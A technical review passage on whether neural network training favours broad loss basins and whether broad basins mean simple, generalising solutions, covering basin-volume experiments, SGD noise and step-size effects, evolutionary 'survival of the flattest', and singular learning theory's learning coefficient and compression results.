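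Mingard's thesis also has newer experiments in which the two methods differ. In one, a network with very large starting weights had an error rate of 9.8% after training, compared with 41% for a typical random solution. A majority vote among the random solutions would have had an error rate of about 10%, so training had found something close to their consensus, which individual solutions rarely match. In another experiment, on the CIFAR-10 images, the methods had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. Random solutions misclassified two of the test images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for trained networks.

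### Basin volume and the amount of data

Comparing accuracies tests the volume hypothesis indirectly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the volume of a trained network's basin, meaning the chance that random weights would land in the region around the network where its behaviour stays much the same. This volume fell during training and was smaller for networks that overfitted. They called the results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but said that confirming any specific version would take more research.

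In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (November 2025), Fan, Sandlund and Ko measured how basin volume depends on the size of the dataset. They trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured all the basins using the training loss on the same small dataset. For most tasks, they counted weights as inside the basin while the loss stayed below 0.1, and they measured how far the basin extended in 500 random directions. When the small dataset was 60 MNIST images, a network trained on only those images had a larger basin than one trained on all 60,000. Both fitted the 60 images, but the network with the smaller basin had a test accuracy of about 98%, against 68% for the other. In all four image datasets they tried, training on the small dataset alone led to a larger basin than training on more data. Training on extra images with wrong labels also led to smaller basins.

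Fan and colleagues took this as evidence that training favours large basins, and that more data helps by shrinking the large basins that generalise poorly. This supports the first premise but weakens the link between breadth and generalisation. Another explanation is that a network trained on extra images has to satisfy extra constraints, which may confine it to a narrower part of the original landscape even if breadth has no influence on training. The volumes are also rough, because computing them means raising each distance to the power of the number of weights, so the longest of the 500 distances determines almost the whole result.

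That power also turns small differences in distance into enormous differences in volume. In one MNIST network, the longest distance shrank roughly in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.18, so a thousand times more data shortens it by a factor of about 3.6. With 100,000 weights, the volume would shrink by a factor of around 10⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰.

On two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating points on a spiral, training with larger datasets sometimes found minima with smaller basins than the alternatives, though Fan and colleagues noted that the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds. They also suggested that training might still favour small basins if there are enough of them, since the hypothesis concerns their total volume. They may be right, but that would mean the total volume of a class of solutions matters more than the breadth of any one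 optimum, and Wentworth's claim is about the breadth of individual optima.

The basin also shrank steadily during grokking on modular arithmetic, as training continued from 500 to 5,000 epochs and test accuracy rose. Han and colleagues had found that curvature drops during grokking, but they used a different network and measure. Fan and colleagues cite other work in which networks become more compressible as they grok. If this also happened in the networks Fan and colleagues measured, those networks' descriptions got shorter while their basins narrowed, which is the opposite of what the second premise predicts.

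### Noise in training

Noise gives a more direct reason to expect broad optima. Suppose that random kicks of equal average strength in every direction disturb the weights, as heat disturbs molecules. If the noise has temperature T, the long-run probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where L is the loss. Adding up this probability around a minimum with loss L and Hessian H gives the whole basin a weight proportional to

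exp(−L/T) / √(det H)

The factor 1/√(det H) is the basin volume from the determinant argument. If two minima have equal loss and one has 1% more curvature in each of 1,000 directions, the flatter one is about 145 times as probable. The two are equally probable if the sharper one's loss is lower by about 5T. These are long-run probabilities, and training may end long before they settle, because the weights must cross a barrier to move between basins and the expected wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by T.

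The noise in SGD is also very different from heat. It comes from the random choice of examples for each batch, and its overall strength depends roughly on the step size divided by the batch size. It also varies with the model's parameters. With squared error, it disappears when the model fits every example perfectly, because every example's gradient is then zero. SGD with small enough steps can therefore stay at such a minimum indefinitely, even if the minimum is sharp.

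When some error remains, SGD's noise tends to be strongest in the directions of high curvature. If the noise's variance is exactly proportional to curvature, the weights spread out equally in every direction around the minimum, because the stronger noise in steep directions is offset by a stronger pull back towards the minimum. If the weights have variance s² in each direction, this spread raises the average loss by ½s² times the sum of the curvatures. Basin volume depends on the product of the curvatures instead. For example, a minimum with curvatures 10 and 0.05 has a basin 1.4 times as large as one with curvatures 1 and 1, but the noise raises its loss five times as much. SGD noise of this kind therefore favours optima that are broad in the sense of Wentworth's October post, meaning that a typical small change does little harm, but not necessarily optima that are broad in the December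 sense of volume.

### Step size and stability

The step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle into. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, so with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle into a minimum with curvature above 20. If the curvature is 30, the factor is −2, and each step moves the weights to the other side of the minimum and twice as far away.

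This limits the curvature only in the sharpest direction. Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 25 in one direction and 0.01 in 999 others, and a second minimum has a curvature of 10 in all 1,000. The first basin is about 10¹⁴⁹⁸ times larger, but gradient descent with a step of 0.1 can settle only in the second.

Simon and colleagues describe what happens at this limit when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step. The largest curvature usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, a regime called the edge of stability. Once the curvature passes the limit, the weights start to oscillate across the valley, which pushes them towards flatter regions. In these experiments, gradient descent therefore moved towards sharper regions until the step size prevented it from going further.

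Cohen and colleagues (2025) worked out this effect for several optimisers that use the whole dataset at each step, and showed that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, plus a penalty on curvature, closely reproduces the path of training in realistic networks. In earlier experiments, larger steps and smaller batches both led to lower curvature, and Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches gave larger basins and better test accuracy. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have similar results for SGD only in specialised settings. These results are fairly good evidence that large steps keep training away from sharp minima, but a penalty on curvature can still favour a minimum with a smaller basin.

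### Contrary results in very small networks

The 2022 sprint team tested the premise directly in *Broad Basins and Data Compression*. They trained small networks on XOR, a task with four examples in which the output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They trained each network from 150 random starting points and counted the nearly flat directions at the minimum it reached. They expected most runs to reach the maximum possible number, but the most common number was slightly lower, and runs that reached the maximum became rarer as the networks got wider.

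Their expectation relied on the idea that a set of minima with fewer dimensions would attract a negligible share of starting points, but a set's dimension does not determine the size of its basin of attraction. For example, if a loss over two parameters x and y equals x², its minima form a line, and gradient descent reaches that line from every starting point in the plane.

Another of their explanations was that the less flat minima have more copies. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged, so each distinct ordering of the units gives another copy of a minimum. Three units can be ordered in six ways if they are all different, but in only three if two are identical. Networks with duplicated units may therefore have more flat directions but fewer copies.

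The team also suggested a link to the asymptotic equipartition property, a result in information theory about what long random sequences typically look like. Suppose each of 20 directions in a network has an 80% chance of being flat, independently of the others. The most likely single outcome is that all 20 are flat, but this happens in only about 1% of runs, because there are many different combinations in which 16 are flat. With 40 directions, all of them are flat in about 0.01% of runs. Nobody has shown that the directions behave this way, but the example reproduces both features of the results.

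A reader suggested that the result might be explained by the steepness of the other directions, which Hebbar's count of dimensions also left out. A minimum with one fewer flat direction can have a larger basin if its other directions slope gently. The experiment is therefore evidence against using the number of flat directions to predict where training ends, but it did not measure basin volume.

Hebbar reported similar results in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the dimension of a solution surface did little to predict which solution training would find. In further experiments, the more spare parameters a network had, the less often training found a solution with extra flat directions. Hebbar guessed that this was because larger networks have more of the less flat solutions. Generalisation also became more consistent between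 runs as the number of spare parameters grew, so something other than the number of flat directions was steering training towards similar functions.

### Survival of the flattest

Mutation can favour a broad fitness peak over a higher, sharper one. Suppose an organism on a sharp peak has 10 offspring, 30% of which escape harmful mutation, and one on a lower, flatter peak has 6, 70% of which escape. If harmful mutations are always fatal, an average of 3 offspring survive on the sharp peak and 4.2 on the flat one, so selection favours the flat peak. At a twentieth of the mutation rate, about 94% and 98% escape, and selection favours the sharp peak, with 9.4 survivors to 5.9. The advantage switches at about 60% of the original mutation rate.

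Wilke and colleagues named this effect "survival of the flattest" in 2001, after testing it with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common type in the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then made the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower type won once the mutation rate was high enough, because mutations did it less harm.

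Later experiments found the effect in biological systems. Codoñer and colleagues (2006) infected chrysanthemums with two viroids (small infectious RNA molecules). The faster-growing viroid normally won, but the slower one gained the advantage when ultraviolet light raised the mutation rate. Sanjuán and colleagues (2007) found that mutation-causing chemicals could also reverse the result of a competition between two populations of an RNA virus.

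These experiments are good evidence that selection can favour breadth at high mutation rates. Breadth here means the share of mutations that do little harm, which is closer to Wentworth's October definition than to the volume of the whole basin. The experiments put the two types in direct competition, so they do not show that a population on a sharp peak would move to a flatter one.

At low mutation rates, breadth gives only a small advantage, which chance can outweigh. *Selection As Noisy Channel* explains that selection reliably favours a fitness advantage only if the advantage multiplied by the effective population size is much greater than 1. If a flatter peak reduces the chance of a fatal mutation from 0.2% to 0.1% per generation, its advantage over an equally high but sharper peak is about 0.1%. Selection will then reliably favour the flatter peak only if the effective population size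 is well above 1,000.

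## Basin volume in singular learning theory

The Hessian formula gives a basin infinite volume if any curvature is zero. This is normal in neural networks, because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and the loss is constant along the directions that connect them. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, can still compare the volumes of such basins.

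In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, discusses these directions. Some exist everywhere, such as the rescaling of ReLU weights, and he considers those fairly boring. Others exist only at certain solutions. For example, suppose a network has one more hidden unit than it needs, with one weight in and one weight out, and the unit outputs zero when its input is zero. Either weight can vary without affecting the network's output while the other is zero, but they can't both be nonzero, so the settings that leave the output unchanged form two crossing lines.

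### How fast a basin shrinks

Watanabe's theory describes how the volume of a basin changes as the loss tolerance e gets smaller. Suppose the parameter space is bounded and the loss is analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. As e approaches zero, the volume behaves like

c · e^λ · (−log e)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the basin shrinks slowly. Four simple losses show how this works:

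| Loss | Region within tolerance e | λ | m | Shrinkage as e goes from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval of length 2√e | 1/2 | 1 | 10-fold |
| w⁴ | Interval of length 2e^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 3.2-fold |
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of area πe | 1 | 1 | 100-fold |
| w₁²w₂², weights between −1 and 1 | Cross of area 2√e·log(1/e) + 4√e | 1/2 | 2 | 5.9-fold |

The last loss, that of the surplus hidden unit, has a cross-shaped basin whose arms get thinner further from the centre. Integrating the arms' width along their length gives the logarithm.

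When the loss is a sum of squares, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of squares. In Murfet's example, only eight of the ten variables appear in the loss, so the minima form a two-dimensional plane and λ is 4. For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters and no redundancy, λ is d/2. The learning coefficient therefore extends Hebbar's count of important directions to cases like w⁴ and the cross, where the count fails.

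Like Hebbar's count, though, λ doesn't measure steepness. It is 1/2 for both of the losses w² and 100w², although the second has a narrower basin. A small λ therefore doesn't by itself mean that a basin is large.

The rescaling objection does not apply to λ, because λ ignores steepness. In the two-weight example (w₁w₂ − 1)², λ is 1/2 at both solutions, although one is much sharper. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that Lau and colleagues proved the general result that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the local learning coefficient unchanged. The coefficient is called "local" because the volume is measured only near one minimum.

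### Fit against complexity

In Bayesian learning, the posterior gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL). Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each example. Differences in loss much smaller than 1/n barely change this factor. A whole basin therefore gets a weight of roughly exp(−nL) times its volume at a tolerance of 1/n, and that volume shrinks like n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the weight, known as the free energy, is

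nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The posterior favours basins with low free energy, so it trades fit against complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 40. With 10,000 examples, the second solution gains 100 from its better fit but pays about 276 for its extra complexity, so the posterior favours the first. The preference switches at about 31,000 examples. Murfet describes Bayesian learning in these models as a series of such jumps, from simpler solutions to more accurate and complex ones.

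Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones. They sample with probability proportional to exp(−tL), times a factor that keeps the samples close by, and multiply the average rise in the loss L by t. The average rise is 1/(2t) for the loss w² and 1/(4t) for w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4. In a real network, the samples come from gradient steps with added noise, and nobody has proved that this procedure samples correctly for all neural networks.

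### A code that gives broad hypotheses short names

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used the volume law to prove a theorem about description length. In their two-part code, the sender first names a probability distribution and then sends the data using the best code for that distribution.

The sender and receiver share a model, such as a network architecture, and a finite grid of the distributions it can produce. The grid is fine enough that every distribution the model can produce lies within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from some grid point. The name of each grid point has length

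log(total volume of parameter space / volume of settings within ε of that point)

This is the same ratio as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's, but with the whole region instead of a box. A finer grid fits the data better but needs longer names for its points. The best spacing is proportional to 1/n. The best-fitting distribution is itself about 1/n from the truth, so greater precision would be wasted.

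The theorem compares this code with the ideal one, which the sender and receiver could use if they already knew the true distribution. This code is longer by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a term that stays bounded with high probability. With a million examples, the leading term is about 10,000 bits for an ordinary model with 1,000 parameters (λ = 500), and about 2,000 bits if redundancy lowers λ to 100.

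The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the model can represent this distribution exactly. It also assumes a finite set of possible outcomes, a bounded parameter space, an analytic loss, a fixed positive minimum for every probability, and a technical condition on the variance. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a "severe theoretical weakness" for language. They suggest that the assumption is reasonable for pretraining if each chunk of text counts as one example, but the theory does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

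This is the most precise version of the compression premise so far, but it is partly circular in the same way as the sprint team's argument. Urdshals and colleagues proved that assigning short codewords to broad hypotheses makes an efficient code for the data.

### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether networks with a higher estimated λ are harder to compress in practice. They used public checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They mainly compressed the models by quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint they found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5.

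Checkpoints with a higher λ needed more values. The relation was nearly linear over a large range of training steps, with an R² of at least 0.98. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and a cruder way of choosing the range of values gave worse fits.

Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the team replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with a higher λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation flattened late in the largest model's training. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight did more harm at a higher λ, as expected. The harm from noise of a fixed size had no such simple relation to λ, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads gave such uneven results that the team did not compare them with λ.

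These correlations are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests. In most of the models, the estimated λ rises smoothly during training, and the plots of compressibility against training step look much like the plots against λ, so anything else that grows steadily during training might correlate with compressibility equally well.

The theoretical link to quantisation is also loose. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that the bits needed per weight should be about (λ/d) log₂(1/e), because a grid cell should have no more volume than the basin. But a cell can have less volume than the basin and still extend outside it. For example, if the loss is w₁² and a second weight w₂ is free, the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/e) bits per weight. But w₁ needs ½ log₂(1/e) bits, and a grid that treats all weights alike must use as many for w₂. The formula also predicts a linear relationship for the number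 of bits, while the reported fits are for the number of values, which grows exponentially with the bits, though an exponential curve can look straight over a short enough range.

Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ to be in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they consider these values unrealistic. The estimates also depend on t, and they were too unstable to use at the only value of t with a theoretical justification. The team therefore compared only checkpoints of the same model, with the same settings.

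### Short names and short programs

A short name in this code is short relative to an architecture, and an architecture can make complicated functions cheap. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, illustrated this with a model that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit the data point (1, 1). Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ because more of the parameters around it are free, even though the constant is intuitively simpler.

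Some commenters doubted this calculation, and it does need correcting. On that single data point, λ is 1/2 at every perfect fit. If there are enough data to identify the function, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, which still favours x⁴, but only by a power of a logarithm.

A smaller model, ax⁴ + b⁵, is a better example of Skalse's point. If the true function is x⁴, b must be near zero, where its contribution to the error grows only as b¹⁰ and adds just 1/10 to λ, for a total of 3/5. If the true function is the constant 1, b must be near 1, where the error grows quadratically, and λ is 1. The posterior's complexity penalty is therefore smaller for x⁴ than for a constant.

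Murfet agreed in the comments that λ measures complexity relative to a model and is not the same thing as Kolmogorov complexity. Another reply pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity is also relative, because it depends on the programming language. That dependence is only up to a constant, since a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one universal language to another. Nobody has proved a similar result for network architectures. Skalse expected low λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks, and objected only that this is an assumption added to the theory. Murfet accepted that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks, among all singular models, generalise well.

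Murfet has also shown that degeneracy can come from error correction. In his example, a universal Turing machine runs a program with a small probability of misreading one of its symbols. If a single misreading can change the output, the loss generally grows as the square of that probability, and the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings, the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). Two programs of the same length that fit the data equally well can therefore have different values of λ because one tolerates errors better, so a broad optimum might be robust without being short.

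In 2026 there were several attempts to connect networks to program length directly. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, started from the Solomonoff distribution, which gives each string of data the probability that a universal computer would output it when running a random program. They constructed a single program that draws weights from a model's prior, on a grid that gets finer as the program runs, and then generates data from them. The probability that it produces a given dataset is always within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that the Bayesian model gives to the same dataset. It follows that the dataset's code length under the Solomonoff distribution is at most

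nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant

if the model meets conditions much like those of the two-part code, though it need not contain the true distribution.

This bound gives the implication that the compression premise needs, from a low λ to a short description. But the description is of the data, and the constant includes the length of a program for the architecture. An architecture with a million random bits built into it would add a million bits to that constant. The converse does not hold, because data with a high λ may have a short program that the architecture represents badly.

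Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result for transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, and K is large, the smallest weight norm with which such a transformer can compute the function is about K/log₂K in suitable units. The logarithm appears because the positions of the non-zero weights also store information, and specifying each position takes a logarithmic number of bits. By this formula, a function whose shortest program has a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size.

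But small weights are not the same as a large volume, and Musat found that the result does not extend easily to random weights. As networks with independently drawn weights get larger, either small-norm networks become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever outputs anything. Musat left open whether, in the first case, the weights could still favour short programs in some other way. So there is still no proof that the functions that fill the most weight space have the shortest programs.

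Training may not find a short solution even where one exists. Shaw and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that transformers have training objectives whose minimum compresses any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the model's resource limits increase. On an algorithmic task, an objective of this type favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to reach it.

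### From posteriors to gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian posteriors, so its results may not apply to networks trained by gradient descent. Skalse did not consider this a serious objection, because earlier experiments had found that the two behave similarly. Murfet thought they probably differ more than Skalse believed, and told Filan that no rigorous theory justifies applying results about Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent. The comparisons of trained networks with random guesses support Murfet's caution, at least for small datasets.

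Some evidence suggests that the theory's picture also applies to neural network training. Murfet and colleagues trained transformers with about three million parameters on text and found four or five distinct stages of training, most of them hard to see in the loss alone. Urdshals and colleagues cite a study of a very small network in which the loss fell as λ rose, under both Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent. These results suggest that both processes move towards more complex solutions when those solutions fit better. They don't show that gradient descent favours the solution with the lower λ when two solutions fit equally well.

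### Volume at realistic tolerances

The exponent λ determines which basins are largest only as the tolerance goes to zero, which in the Bayesian setting means unlimited data. Skalse doubted that the most singular points would dominate the posterior under realistic conditions. The cross-shaped basin of w₁²w₂² approaches this limit slowly. A square extending 0.1 in each direction from the crossing contains half of the basin's area only when the tolerance is below about 10⁻⁷, and nine-tenths only when it is below about 10⁻³⁹. Since the tolerance corresponds to 1/n, reaching nine-tenths would take about 10³⁹ data points, more than any dataset could contain.

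The same issue came up in a discussion of Scherlis and Belrose's estimates of basin volume, which use a fixed tolerance. One participant asked why singular learning theory discards the constant c. Another answered that in the limit a basin with more free dimensions always has the larger volume, however small its constant, and that even with weights of finite precision the constant would have to be enormous to matter. The first participant replied that the constant's relative importance falls only as 1/log n. A 301-dimensional ball is not usefully bigger than a 300-dimensional ball with a much larger radius.

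In networks with many parameters, the constant can easily be large enough to outweigh a difference in λ. With a million examples, one extra free direction lowers λ by 1/2 and multiplies a basin's weight by about 1,000. Having 2% less curvature in each of 1,000 directions would multiply another basin's weight by about 20,000.

A related criticism is that real networks may have no exact singularities. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that almost any small mismatch between the architecture and the task removes them. For example, the loss w⁴ has a λ of 1/4, but adding 0.001w² raises it to 1/2. The basin's volume still shrinks as if λ were 1/4 until the loss tolerance falls to about one in a million, so the true λ gives the wrong scaling at realistic tolerances.

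The post gives two more realistic cases. One is approximating a network's weight matrix by a product of smaller matrices. The matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its components, tend to fall off gradually, with no clear gap between the important ones and those that are practically zero. According to the post, treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate at which it grows with the amount of data. The other case is a network that learns modular addition, where the main term in the free energy comes from the combined behaviour of many neurons, not from any single singular point.

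The post's author still values experiments that estimate λ, but regards them as measurements at a particular scale. The settings in the Pythia study fit that reading. Urdshals and colleagues set t to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights had an average loss about 3.3 above the trained network's. That is more than six times the 0.5 rise they allowed in the compression tests, and very far from a tolerance of zero.
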